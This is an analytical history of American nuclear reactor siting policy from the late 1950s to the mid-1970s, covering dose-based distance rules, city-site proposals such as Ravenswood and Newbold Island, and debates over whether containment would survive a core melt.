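TID-14844 assumes that the core of a pressurised-water reactor melts and releases into the building all of its noble gases (xenon and krypton, which react with almost nothing), half of its iodine and 1 percent of its solid fission products. Together these carry about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. Half of the escaped iodine then sticks to walls and equipment, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the air.

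In the assumed accident, the building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day until the iodine has decayed. The air is very stable, and the wind blows steadily in one direction at one metre per second. The staff thought such weather occurred between 15 and 25 percent of the time in most of the United States.

Most of the thyroid dose comes from iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. The leak is so slow that nearly all of it decays inside the containment. By the document's figures, only about 0.3 percent of the core's iodine-131 reaches the outside air.

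For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, the calculation puts the edge of the low population zone and the nearest town at 13.3 and 17.7 miles, the same as in the AEC's draft table, but lengthens the exclusion distance from 0.7 to 0.88 miles. The staff said they wanted a method whose results matched the AEC's existing practice, and they tried it on fifteen reactors that companies and agencies had proposed or begun. Five were closer to the site boundary or to a town than the method allowed. For instance, Con Ed's reactor at Indian Point had an exclusion distance of 0.30 miles, while the method gave 0.48.

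The calculation is weaker evidence because it was meant to match existing practice. If the staff judged their assumptions partly by whether the results matched that practice, the match is not evidence that the assumptions were right.

### What a tighter building is worth

In the weather that the staff assumed, the thyroid dose falls with the distance raised to the power 1.5, so a person ten times as far away receives about a thirty-second of the dose. Turning this round gives a simple formula for the low population zone:

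d = 13.3 × (P/1500 × L/0.1 × F)^(2/3)

Here d is the distance in miles, P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, L is the leak rate in percent per day, and F is the fraction of the airborne iodine that sprays and filters do not remove. TID-14844 assumes that neither removes any, so its F is 1. The table applies the formula to the 1,500-megawatt reactor.

| Assumption | Edge of low population zone | Nearest town |
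|---|---|---|
| Leak of 0.1% a day, no filter | 13.3 miles | 17.7 miles |
| Leak of 0.05% a day, no filter | 8.4 miles | 11.2 miles |
| Leak of 0.1% a day, 90% of iodine removed | 2.9 miles | 3.8 miles |
| Leak of 0.1% a day, 99% of iodine removed | 0.6 miles | 0.8 miles |

A filter that removes nine-tenths of the iodine shrinks the low population zone from about 556 square miles to 26. DiNunno and colleagues thought that sprays and filters could reduce the dose by a factor of anywhere from 10 to 1,000, so the last row is well within what an applicant might have claimed. (At that range radiation shining straight out of the building begins to matter too, and the formula ignores it.)

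Applicants had good reason to claim credit for sprays and filters, because few places near a utility's customers are empty enough for a large plant without it. If the regulator counted neither, a modern plant of 3,000 megawatts would need a low population zone of 21 miles and would have to be at least 28 miles from the nearest town.

The dose rises as fast as the filters' performance drops. If a utility builds with the last row's distances and the filters don't work at all, a person at the edge of the zone could receive a hundred times the limit, or 30,000 rem to the thyroid. A broken pipe fills the building with steam, and damp charcoal catches less iodine. Premise 2 can be tested, but the tests have to reproduce the conditions of the accident.

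### WASH-740

The Atomic Energy Commission had already published an estimate of what could happen if the containment building failed. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, the 1957 study usually called WASH-740, modelled a hypothetical reactor thirty miles from a major city that released half of its fission products. The reactor produced 500 megawatts of heat, a sixth of the output of a modern plant.

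Congress had asked for the study while preparing a law on who would pay for a nuclear accident. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the worst case as a sudden loss of coolant combined with failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. The estimated property damage was $7 billion, in addition to the 3,400 deaths. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaigners' magazine, also reports up to 43,000 injuries and up to 150,000 square miles of contaminated land, an area slightly larger than Montana. The size of such an area depends heavily on how much contamination land must have before it is counted.

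TID-14844 would allow a reactor of the same 500 megawatts to stand 8.7 miles from a town rather than thirty, almost entirely because of the containment building. WASH-740 assumes that half of everything in the core escapes, while TID-14844 assumes that only about 0.3 percent of the iodine-131 does, and even smaller fractions of the solids.

The AEC defended nuclear power by saying that the WASH-740 accident would almost certainly never happen. It had asked experts to estimate the odds. Some refused because they thought a number for something so uncertain would be meaningless. Others gave estimates, and the AEC settled on an "exceedingly low" probability, in the range of one in a million per reactor each year. It added that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

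In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, which found worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident from the operating record. Because the record was so short, it could establish only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among a thousand reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgment with data on failures, put the chance between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion per year. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

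### What makes an accident credible

Critics of the method objected that it tests a plant only against the accident its analysts have chosen. Even if a plant passes comfortably, the result is no evidence of how it would fare in an accident they excluded as not credible. WASH-740, the AEC's own study, estimated that such an accident at a reactor thirty miles from a city could kill thousands of people.

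The adequacy of containment therefore depends on which accidents count as "credible". If the word means "likely enough to plan for", applying it requires at least a rough probability and a cut-off, and the AEC had neither. It relied on competent people who agreed that the worst cases were very unlikely. They may well have been right, but calling those cases "not credible" only recorded their agreement and gave the public no separate reason to believe it. An applicant who shows that the building would contain the worst credible accident is still assuming that no worse accident is likely enough to plan for.

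The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought it arbitrary to regulate reactors by a few selected accidents. In 1967 he proposed that analysts consider the full range of accidents, from small and frequent to large and rare, and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Analysts would then no longer ignore an accident because someone had left it out of the selected set, but his method required probabilities that nobody had.

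In the same decade, General Electric argued that the AEC's choice of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The company had an interest in this argument, since it wanted the AEC to rely more on emergency cooling and less on containment. But the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began much as the company had warned, with a valve that stuck open and operators who misread what was happening, rather than with a break in a large pipe.

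### A stand-in for many accidents

Regulators replied that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the assumed accident, which did not require anyone to believe that this particular pipe would break. A footnote to the 1962 rule let applicants use a major accident "hypothesized for purposes of site analysis", as long as no credible accident would be more hazardous. The assumed release was deliberately severe so that it could represent many accidents that nobody had specified. On this reasoning, a site that could tolerate a melted core could also tolerate any smaller failures the analysts had missed.

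This reply is stronger than it may sound, because DiNunno and colleagues assumed a release without counting the emergency cooling that engineers had installed to stop the core from melting. They also listed how far their other assumptions might exaggerate the dose.

| Assumption in TID-14844 | How far it might overstate the dose |
|---|---|
| The leak never slows, although the pressure falls | 5 to 10 times |
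| The wind never changes direction during a leak that lasts for days | 2 to 50 times |
| The air is very stable | 5 to 1,000 times, in the weather found about three-quarters of the time |
| Sprays and filters do nothing | 10 to 1,000 times |

Even at their lowest estimates, the safety margins for the leak and the wind multiply to a factor of ten. But the staff admitted that more of the core's contents could reach the air than they had assumed. They had assumed a quarter of the iodine would, so the true amount could be at most four times as great. The margins are therefore probably large enough to cover a mistake about the iodine, as long as the building holds.

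They are much less convincing if the building fails. At 0.1 percent a day, a building leaks only one part in 12,000 of its contents in two hours. If it opened at the start and emptied within that time, a person at the exclusion boundary could breathe about 12,000 times as much iodine as the calculation allows. Over the whole passage of the cloud, about 87 times as much iodine-131 would escape, because it would no longer have time to decay indoors. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that losing the containment at the outset would make the consequences worse by "many orders of magnitude", but they did not include it in the accident, even though a melted core might itself break the building.

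The stand-in was also severe for iodine but not for the solids. The calculation assumes that only 1 percent of them enter the building, and the staff noted that the release of long-lived fission products could in theory be up to 99 times as large. These products include caesium-137, which takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. Belles and colleagues report that Sandia's 1982 study of severe accidents assumed the release of 65 percent of the core's caesium. Caesium does harm largely by settling on the ground, where it can keep people away for decades. A test that counts the dose only while the cloud passes omits this loss, which might be the largest one for a city.

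Specialists at the time seem to have relied on the containment building more completely than the word "credible" suggests. Alvin Weinberg, a longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that before the late 1960s specialists had counted on containment to keep radioactivity from escaping "in every case".

### The dose test since 1997

For reactors whose builders applied after January 1997, the NRC replaced the separate limits for the whole body and the thyroid with a single limit of 25 rem total effective dose equivalent. This measure adds the dose from radiation outside the body to the dose from radioactive material breathed in, and weights each organ by how much harm a dose to it is likely to do. The thyroid's weight is 0.03, so 300 rem to the thyroid counts as 9 rem.

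The change relaxes the limit for iodine alone, because a thyroid dose would have to exceed 800 rem to break the new limit by itself. The new limit can be stricter for a mixed release. The old rule allowed 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid together, which is 34 rem on the new scale. The new measure also counts the dose to the rest of the body from inhaled caesium and other solids.

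The NRC also changed the timing. The 1962 test covered the first two hours after the release began, which made sense when analysts assumed that the whole release reached the building's air at once. Later research showed that fission products leave a melting core in stages, so an applicant must now find the worst two hours, whenever they occur. Older plants did not all have to redo their analyses, and Belles and colleagues note that TID-14844 may still be part of the licensing basis for some of them.

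More realistic assumptions about releases, combined with credit for sprays and filters, cut the distances sharply. *Population-Related Siting Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2019), a draft by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, quotes the NRC's 1996 expectation that the design-basis accidents of new reactors would probably meet the test at a quarter of a mile or less. NRC regulations set no minimum size for the exclusion area or the low population zone. The required distance to the nearest town still depends on how far the low population zone extends, so a plant whose containment performs well enough in the calculations could meet that requirement with a town less than half a mile away.

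## Reactors proposed for cities, 1956 to 1973

In January 1956, six years before the AEC adopted its siting rule, a group of companies led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The site was 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo, so by later standards it was hardly a city site. But the design was so new that the AEC's advisers doubted whether 29 miles was enough.

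### The Fermi reactor

The companies named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium. A fast breeder uses fast-moving neutrons to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, and can make at least as much fuel as it burns. Fermi was to generate 100 megawatts of electricity, while the AEC's one breeder, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, generated 1.7. In November 1955 the Idaho reactor's core partly melted during a test of how the reaction changed as the core heated up. An operator misunderstood an order and used a slow method of stopping the reaction instead of the fast one, and the accident took about two seconds.

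In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who reviewed safety for the AEC, wrote that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". Nobody had built a prototype, or shown that the containment building would survive if the core melted and the pieces fell together in a way that restarted the chain reaction. Mazuzan and Walker quote a letter in which Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's review and one of the committee's optimists, explained why the lack of a prototype mattered. He expected "serious surprises" from any technology this new, many of them in details that looked trivial. A prototype can reveal problems that engineers would not have thought to test for.

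The AEC's staff thought the company could solve these problems during construction, and in August the commissioners approved a permit by three votes to one. One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily approve one until an applicant had met the reasonable safety requirements. He thought the chances of meeting them were "very good" and did not want to delay an important programme. The conditional permit let the company build the reactor but not run it until it had answered the safety questions.

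Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. They argued that once the company had spent its money, the pressure to let the reactor run would be irresistible, so the AEC had to settle the safety question before construction. The AEC replied that the company was building at its own risk. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the unions. The majority also held that Congress had not meant the AEC to allow a reactor near so many people without "compelling reasons".

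That ruling would have required anyone proposing a reactor near a city to justify the location as well as the design, but the Supreme Court reversed it a year later, in June 1961, by seven votes to two. The Court held that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until it licensed the reactor to operate. The majority found no merit in the "compelling reasons" requirement. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, because the law left that judgment to the AEC. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had acknowledged in a letter to a senator that the AEC could make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

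The reactor started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, while it was running at low power, a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two of about a hundred assemblies partly melted. Engineers had added the plates late in the design to protect the bottom of the vessel from molten fuel. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous release reached the public.

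Both sides could claim some support from the accident. Brooks had predicted a surprise in an apparently trivial detail, and the part that failed was meant to make the reactor safer. But the accident stayed small and did not harm the public. It was a weak test of the containment, since little fuel melted and the reactor had not run long enough at high power to build up a full stock of fission products.

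### Ravenswood

Con Ed's proposed Ravenswood plant in Queens was much bolder. The company wanted to build it on the East River, about a mile and a half from both Central Park and the United Nations. According to The New York Times, its output would exceed that of all the country's other nuclear plants combined. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) gives the population within five miles as three million at night and five million during the day. That is roughly 75 to 125 times as many people as the NRC's density guidance now allows.

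For a reactor of this power, the AEC's sample calculation gave an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest sizeable town. Con Ed's exclusion area measured only 675 by 550 feet, so the company had to base its whole case on engineering.

Con Ed had practical reasons for wanting the site. Transmission lines in the city cost about $3 million a mile because many had to go underground. The company was already building an oil-fired plant on the same site, and a second plant burning coal or oil would have made the air worse. Strikes by miners and carriers had interrupted its coal supplies, and it had no room in the city to store large reserves.

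An ordinary containment building leaks slowly outwards. Con Ed proposed to prevent this with two steel linings, each a quarter of an inch thick, set two feet apart with porous concrete between them. Five and a half feet of reinforced concrete would surround both. Pumps would keep the gap between the linings below atmospheric pressure, so air would leak into it from both sides. While the pumps worked, they would return any gas that collected there to the inside of the building. Water sprays would limit the pressure inside the building, and if a cooling pipe broke, two independent systems would flood the core with borated water, which absorbs neutrons.

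The company claimed that this building would hold even if all the coolant escaped and the entire core melted. This claim goes further than the argument from containment requires. If it were true, it would matter little whether engineers had correctly identified the worst credible accident, because the building would also contain one that most of them considered incredible. Harland Forbes, Con Ed's chairman, told Time that the plant was "the ultimate in safety". He later stated premise 4 plainly: "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," he said, whether they affected 500 people or five million.

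### Objections in Queens and Washington

In February 1963, between 250 and 300 people came to a church auditorium in Queens to hear the company explain its plan. They listened politely until Robert Beardsly, a biology professor at Manhattan College, said that no dose of radiation was safe. The borough president then drew loud applause when he declared his opposition to the plan. Residents formed committees and wrote to the AEC. Most of the writers objected to a nuclear plant in a metropolitan area, but few objected to nuclear power elsewhere. In April, Forbes told Congress that some of the questions people had raised were "rather silly" and that the public had come to accept nuclear plants as it did any others.

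The next day, David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the same congressional committee that he "would not dream" of living in Queens with a large atomic plant there. Under his chairmanship the AEC had kept reactors in isolated places, and he doubted that safety features had improved enough since then to justify city sites. In November his successor Glenn Seaborg answered, without naming him, that the AEC's reviews were extremely conservative and that he would gladly live next door to a modern nuclear plant. Lilienthal complained that this prejudged an application still before the AEC.

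Neither Seaborg's offer nor Lilienthal's reluctance to live in Queens is evidence about the containment. Seaborg could accept the risk for his own family and still think it unwise to place three million people within reach of the same accident. But Lilienthal also doubted how far safety engineering had come, which the AEC could investigate.

In June the City Council heard 59 witnesses in a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing on a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city. A state senator from Queens said that nobody had yet invented an accident-proof machine, which was true but did not answer Con Ed's claim that it could contain an accident. Walker reports that a *New York Times* editorial that August made a more useful objection, that Con Ed had still not clearly explained why the plant had to be in the heart of the city.

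### What the regulators concluded

The AEC's staff examined the containment first, because there was no point in reviewing the rest of the plant if the containment was inadequate. They asked Con Ed how it would measure leaks, how it would monitor the places where pipes and cables passed through the walls, and how well its filters would work. They also ran a computer study of a major release, which indicated that doses from the design would exceed the limits in the 1962 siting rule even if every safety feature worked as planned.

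In a draft report to the safety committee, the staff called the proposal unacceptable. They wrote that the difficulty of demonstrating a "guaranteed essentially zero release" appeared "overwhelming". This standard was much stricter than the siting rule's dose limits. The staff seem to have reasoned that with so many people nearby, almost any release was too large.

The safety committee members who reviewed the plan began with open minds but soon had doubts. They saw many ways for gas to bypass the double containment. One member suggested looking for another site, but company officials refused because of the cost of transmission.

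Con Ed withdrew its application on January 3, 1964. Forbes told Seaborg that the company could buy a large block of hydroelectric power from Canada on good terms. This explanation had some basis, since negotiations had begun in 1963 and the company had said it would postpone all its new plants if it reached an agreement. Newspapers estimated that the Canadian power would cost five to six mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with six and a half to seven for power from Ravenswood.

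But the Canadian price was for power delivered to the edge of Con Ed's service area in Westchester County, and didn't include the cost of new lines into the city. Con Ed had spent a year saying that this cost was the main reason for building in Queens, and a member of the safety committee noticed the inconsistency. Walker concludes that the regulators' doubts, which they had conveyed informally, undoubtedly played a major part in the withdrawal and may have decided it. That seems right, because cheap Canadian power is a good reason to delay a plant but doesn't explain why a company that expected approval would withdraw its application.

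| Who objected | Objection to Ravenswood | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AEC staff | Doses would exceed the limits even if every safeguard worked | 2 |
| Safety committee's reviewers | Gas could bypass the linings, and even a very small release might be intolerable at this site | 2 and 4 |
| Lilienthal | Safety features had not improved enough to replace isolation | 1 and 2 |
| Beardsly | No dose of radiation is safe | 4 |
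| Most letter-writers | A nuclear plant does not belong in a metropolitan area | 4 |

Beardsly's objection applies to premise 4 because, if no dose is safe, doses below the limit can still kill when millions of people receive them. Nobody seems to have questioned premise 3, that the accident would not break the containment. Within a few years, AEC advisers treated that premise as a serious weakness in the case for large reactors.

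### The limit nobody would publish

Because Con Ed withdrew before the AEC could refuse it, other utilities still did not know whether they could build in a city. Boston Edison tried next, proposing a 600-megawatt reactor in Weymouth in January 1965. The site was nine miles from the centre of Boston, with 250,000 people living within five miles and a million within ten.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked the commissioners to announce that large cities were off limits for the time being. His staff argued that engineers had too little experience with the new safety features. The staff assumed that the worst accident might harm a city as much from 20 or 30 miles away as from inside it. They worried more about a smaller, more likely release, which would do little harm in open country but could threaten many people in a city. A rural site would also be far easier to evacuate.

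The commissioners would not agree to a ban on reactors in cities. AEC officials who developed reactors thought a ban would damage the public image of nuclear safety. The issue was also awkward because the AEC wanted Congress to renew a law under which the government indemnified reactor owners against the cost of a nuclear accident. Congress might wonder why owners needed that protection if the AEC declared reactors safe enough for cities, but a ban would suggest that reactors were not demonstrably safe.

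AEC staff discouraged city sites privately. In January 1966 Richard Doan, who headed reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that he did not expect the staff to approve the Weymouth site without more operating experience. He remarked that nobody at the AEC wanted to say officially that large reactors were unacceptable in cities. The company moved its proposed plant to a site near Plymouth.

The staff then adopted an informal rule to oppose any large reactor with more people around it than Con Ed's second reactor at Indian Point. They later added Zion, between Chicago and Milwaukee, as another benchmark. The populations below are for slightly different distances, but the gap between the approved and abandoned sites is clear.

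| Site | People nearby | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ravenswood | 3 million within 5 miles at night | Company withdrew |
| Weymouth | 250,000 within 5 miles | Company moved to Plymouth |
| Zion | 38,855 within 4 miles | AEC approved |
| Indian Point, second reactor | 38,730 within 4 miles | AEC approved |

Indian Point was an odd choice for a standard. Con Ed had chosen the site before the siting rule existed, and its first reactor had a shorter exclusion distance than the AEC's sample calculation called for. The AEC accepted the site because of extra safety features. The staff were therefore using the most crowded site they had already approved as the limit for future approvals, without an independent argument for that limit. This worked quite well as a practical compromise because it gave utilities some idea of what to expect, but it did not establish how much risk the AEC thought a city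 should bear.

### Burlington and Newbold Island

In December 1966 Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, announced a 993-megawatt reactor at Burlington, eleven miles from Trenton and seventeen from Philadelphia. The area was more densely populated than the one around Indian Point, and the staff bluntly told the company that it was a poor location. The safety committee agreed unanimously. At Price's suggestion, the committee told the company that it did not see how it could endorse the existing proposal, rather than rejecting it outright. This left the company free to amend its application with a different site. In January 1968 the company announced that it would build in Lower Alloways Creek, a sparsely populated township farther down the Delaware River.

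The following year the same company asked about building two reactors, each producing about 3,400 megawatts of heat, on Newbold Island, also in the Delaware. The island was four and a half miles from Trenton and eleven from Philadelphia. Levittown and its neighbouring suburbs, with 70,000 people, began 3.4 miles away. The site looked worse than Burlington by almost any measure of distance, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1969), in *Public Service Electric and Gas Company*, judged it "not unacceptable".

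Part of the reason was an additional barrier, a low-leakage building with filters that would enclose the usual containment. The committee called this approach useful but said it could not yet comment on whether it was adequate. It wanted a more conservative design than usual and more study of leaks or ruptures in the reactor vessel. It also expected similar reactors to have run satisfactorily elsewhere before these started up. Much of the evidence for the site's safety was therefore not yet available, as had been the case at Lagoona Beach.

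The committee held to its opinion four years later in its *Supplemental Report on Newbold Island Nuclear Generating Station* (1973), after the licensing board had ordered a more detailed population study. The study took account of large housing developments planned nearby. The company proposed a low population zone with a radius of one mile, which the containment analysis supported. The committee was confident enough in the containment to accept the site, but it wanted emergency plans to extend several miles beyond that zone.

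By February 1974 the company had moved both reactors to Hope Creek, beside the plant it was building in Lower Alloways Creek. The American Nuclear Society, in *The Atlantic Generating Station*, attributes the cancellation of Newbold Island to "siting reasons". The safety committee had never asked for the move. The new site's low population zone had a five-mile radius and contained about 1,500 people, and the nearest house was two and three-quarter miles away.

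The reactors did not change when the project moved from Newbold Island to Hope Creek, but the requirements for them did. One committee member, Nunzio Palladino, had wanted each reactor at Newbold Island to have its own emergency power supply, because he thought the site called for a more conservative design. In its *Report on Hope Creek Generating Station* (1974), the committee noted that his comments, and those of two colleagues, did not apply at the new site. The longer distance had removed a request for extra equipment, whereas utilities had been offering extra equipment in exchange for a shorter distance.

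This is reasonable if the aim is to limit total expected harm, but it is harder to explain to the 1,500 people near Hope Creek. In 1966 Joseph Rengel, who ran the nuclear power division at Westinghouse, argued that safety was no less important at a remote plant than in a city. He was arguing for city reactors, but a farmer could use the same argument to object to being offered fewer safeguards than someone in Levittown.

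American regulators never settled how much proof of safety a city reactor needed. The AEC let construction begin at Lagoona Beach on the prospect of later evidence, while its staff asked Con Ed to show that its reactor would release almost no radioactive material. A larger nearby population is a good reason to demand more proof, but the AEC never published a scale relating the two. Each company therefore had to propose a plant and see how the regulators reacted to find out what its site required.

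### Ludwigshafen and Ågesta

The German chemical company BASF had a better reason than Con Ed to build in a city, because its main works at Ludwigshafen used enormous amounts of steam, which it could not economically bring from far away. In the late 1960s it planned a nuclear plant at the works to supply steam and electricity. Ludwigshafen and Mannheim, across the Rhine, together had about half a million people.

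The works were also a hazard to the reactor. An explosion there killed more than 500 people in 1921, and another killed about 200 in 1948. A large enough blast might damage the cooling system, the emergency power supply and the containment at the same time, so premise 3 depended partly on how safely BASF ran the rest of its factory.

The federal government put off a decision in 1970, and discussion turned to whether the reactor's pressure vessel could burst. Designers usually treated this as too unlikely to plan for, since the vessel is thick steel that manufacturers test carefully. But a burst could throw heavy fragments at the containment and leave no intact vessel for the emergency cooling water to fill. German authorities wanted burst protection, a second strong structure close around the vessel, though it was expensive and would have made the steel harder to inspect for cracks. BASF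 gave up the project in the 1970s without building the reactor.

Sweden did build a reactor for a suburb, the Ågesta plant south of Stockholm. From 1964 to 1974 it supplied heat to the suburb of Farsta and generated a little electricity. The reactor sat in a cavern blasted out of rock, which served as part of the containment. It initially produced about 65 megawatts of heat, roughly a fiftieth as much as a modern plant. The old American square-root rule would still have required an exclusion radius of two and a half miles, which would have reached into Farsta.

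Ågesta had several advantages over Ravenswood. It held far less radioactive material, the surrounding rock protected it from outside threats, and its customers needed a heat source nearby. In May 1969, however, a cooling-water pipe broke and flooded the turbine hall, and the water short-circuited electrical equipment, including some that controlled safety systems. The operators shut the reactor down without a dangerous release.

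Ågesta's ten years of operation show that a city could accept and use a nuclear plant, but they are weak evidence about rare accidents. Ten years without a large release would, alone, rule out only a rate above about one every three years, at 95 percent confidence. Nobody would have approved a reactor with a risk close to that, so confidence in Ågesta had to come mainly from its small size and the analysis of its design. Con Ed could not have used either to determine whether a plant dozens of times as powerful was safe in Queens.

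## Whether containment fails together with the plant

A containment building protects people nearby only if the accident leaves it intact. At a meeting in November 1965, American safety reviewers treated a melted core and a breached containment as independent events. That assumption was reasonable for a reactor as small as Ågesta's, but within a year several of the reviewers had decided it was wrong for the larger plants utilities were then ordering.

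Independence matters because the chance of a large release is the product of two others:

chance of a large release = chance of a core melt × chance that containment fails, given a melt

With the earlier figures of 1 in 10,000 a year for a melt and 1 in 100 for an unrelated containment failure, the chance of both is 1 in a million a year. If the melt itself gives the containment an even chance of failing, the chance of both is 1 in 20,000 a year, which is fifty times higher.

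Even a small share of common-cause failures can account for most containment failures. If a fraction b of melts breaks the containment, and the containment fails for unrelated reasons in a fraction q of the rest, the chance of containment failure given a melt is b + (1 − b) × q. The table keeps the chance of a melt at 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Melts that break the containment (b) | Unrelated failures (q) | Yearly chance of a large release |
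|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 168,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 196,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the plant and its containment building have no shared causes of failure, making the building ten times more reliable cuts the risk of a release tenfold. If one meltdown in twenty itself breaks the building, the same improvement cuts the risk by only about a seventh. Operators can reduce the chance of the building failing independently by testing doors, valves and seals more often, but those tests don't reduce the chance that a meltdown will break it.

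### A vessel that might burst

Reviewers first worried about the pressure vessel. In 1965 the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, a rural site about forty miles from the city. It would generate 715 megawatts of electricity, considerably more than any plant the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a physicist on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), asked what would happen if the vessel burst. According to Walker, a General Electric representative answered that the containment could withstand a partial break but not "a complete break".

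A burst pressure vessel could cause an accident and remove the protection against it at the same time, as German authorities later feared at Ludwigshafen. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) approved the plant because the site was remote, but set out its concern in a letter, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965). The letter noted that designers generally assumed a sudden, large rupture to be "incredible". The committee agreed that the probability was very low. It still wanted future designs to stop fragments from piercing the containment and to keep the core flooded even if the vessel moved or broke, especially as reactors grew and came closer to cities.

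Manufacturers were annoyed. An unnamed industry representative asked where this kind of worrying would stop. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, believed the industry had reduced the possibility of a massive failure "to zero".

Over the next three years the AEC and the industry tightened the rules for making and inspecting vessels, which made a burst less likely. By July 1968 the committee was pleased with this progress, but it saw much less progress on designs that could survive a burst.

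### Dresden and Indian Point

In 1966 the committee had to review two more applications, one from Commonwealth Edison for a third Dresden reactor identical to the second, and one from Con Ed for a second Indian Point reactor three times as large as the first. Theos Thompson, an engineer on the committee, expected the Dresden review to be very easy. But in June, members asked what a melted core would do to the containment building, and neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer.

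The difficulty was the heat that fission products go on giving off after shutdown. For a reactor that has run for a long time, a standard approximation is

heat after shutdown = 0.066 × P / t^0.2

where P is the reactor's full heat output and t is the time since shutdown in seconds. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 38 megawatts an hour after shutdown, enough to boil away 60 tons of water an hour, and about 20 megawatts a day later. A 200-megawatt reactor produces only 2.5 megawatts after an hour.

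A large molten mass also loses heat less easily. A pool of molten fuel with ten times the volume of a smaller pool of the same shape has only 4.6 times the surface, so more than twice as much heat has to pass through each square metre. Walker notes that the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to their reactors.

The committee's greatest fear was that the fuel would melt through the vessel and the concrete floor and continue into the ground. Engineers called this the China syndrome, as if the fuel were heading through the earth towards China. The molten fuel might also meet water and cause a steam explosion. Hydrogen was a further danger, because the zirconium in the fuel cladding reacts with steam at high temperatures, giving off heat and hydrogen. If 20 tons of zirconium reacted completely, it would produce roughly 900 kilograms of hydrogen.

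Neither manufacturer could promise to stop a melted core. Westinghouse offered to put a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point vessel but did not regard it as a proven safeguard. General Electric offered better emergency cooling. The committee decided to approve both plants and drafted a strongly worded letter asking for designs that could withstand a melt even when emergency cooling failed. It wanted these designs to reach "a high state of development" within two years. Members thought the existing designs were good enough for remote sites but not for populous ones.

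The AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and Seaborg, the chairman, worried about harm to the industry. He offered to set up a task force instead. Some committee members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. The committee eventually agreed to wait and sent a milder letter, ACRS's *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966). In it, the committee asked for prompt research on how large masses of molten fuel interact with water, on steam explosions and hydrogen, and on new safeguards for an accident in which emergency cooling failed. The milder letter omitted the warning that existing designs might be unsuitable for populous sites.

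Committee members were willing to require more of a city reactor than of a rural one, but the AEC's staff insisted that any safety feature required in a city plant would have to be required in every plant. The staff therefore resisted expensive features that seemed necessary only in cities, and they opposed city sites for the foreseeable future. Both groups relied on distance as long as nobody knew how to contain a melted core.

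### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the new task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded national laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the committee that this membership might make the final report too optimistic. The AEC had asked for an answer in about two months and received it after a year. Ergen and a minority of members thought that many of the conclusions rested on judgment rather than solid fact, and they considered dissenting until the others agreed to revise the text.

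Even so, the report of October 1967 was the first official public statement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. If the emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, the task force wrote, existing knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that the containment would hold. The molten fuel might get through it within a few hours or days.

The unpublished update of WASH-740 had also modelled a failed containment, but it assumed that the containment failed by chance, for example because somebody had left a door open. Better management can make such failures rare. Ergen's task force, by contrast, described an accident that itself destroys a containment building in perfect order.

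The AEC published the report with a press release that did not mention the findings, and it withdrew the report number, which made copies harder to find. The task force concluded that builders could place "sufficient reliance" on emergency cooling to prevent a melt, and it recommended only a small effort on designs that could cope with a melted core. This disappointed the ACRS, which had asked for such designs.

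### Preventing the melt instead

If containment will probably fail after a melt, the best way to reduce large releases is to prevent melts. By the autumn of 1966 the AEC had already shifted its emphasis toward prevention. James Young, who ran General Electric's nuclear division, suggested that better emergency cooling might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment meant to limit an accident's effects. Clifford Beck replied for the AEC staff that plants needed both kinds of protection until the probability of a major accident was negligible.

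The shift left premise 3 in place, because the same question arose about emergency cooling. The system has to work in a plant that has just suffered a violent accident, and engineers soon found ways the accident might disable it. The cooling water has to flow between the fuel tubes, but ACRS (1967) complained that researchers were paying too little attention to deformed fuel. Hot zirconium that has reacted with steam becomes brittle and may shatter, leaving a heap of fuel that water can't easily get through. Pouring cold water into a hot vessel might even crack it, so emergency cooling could damage another barrier.

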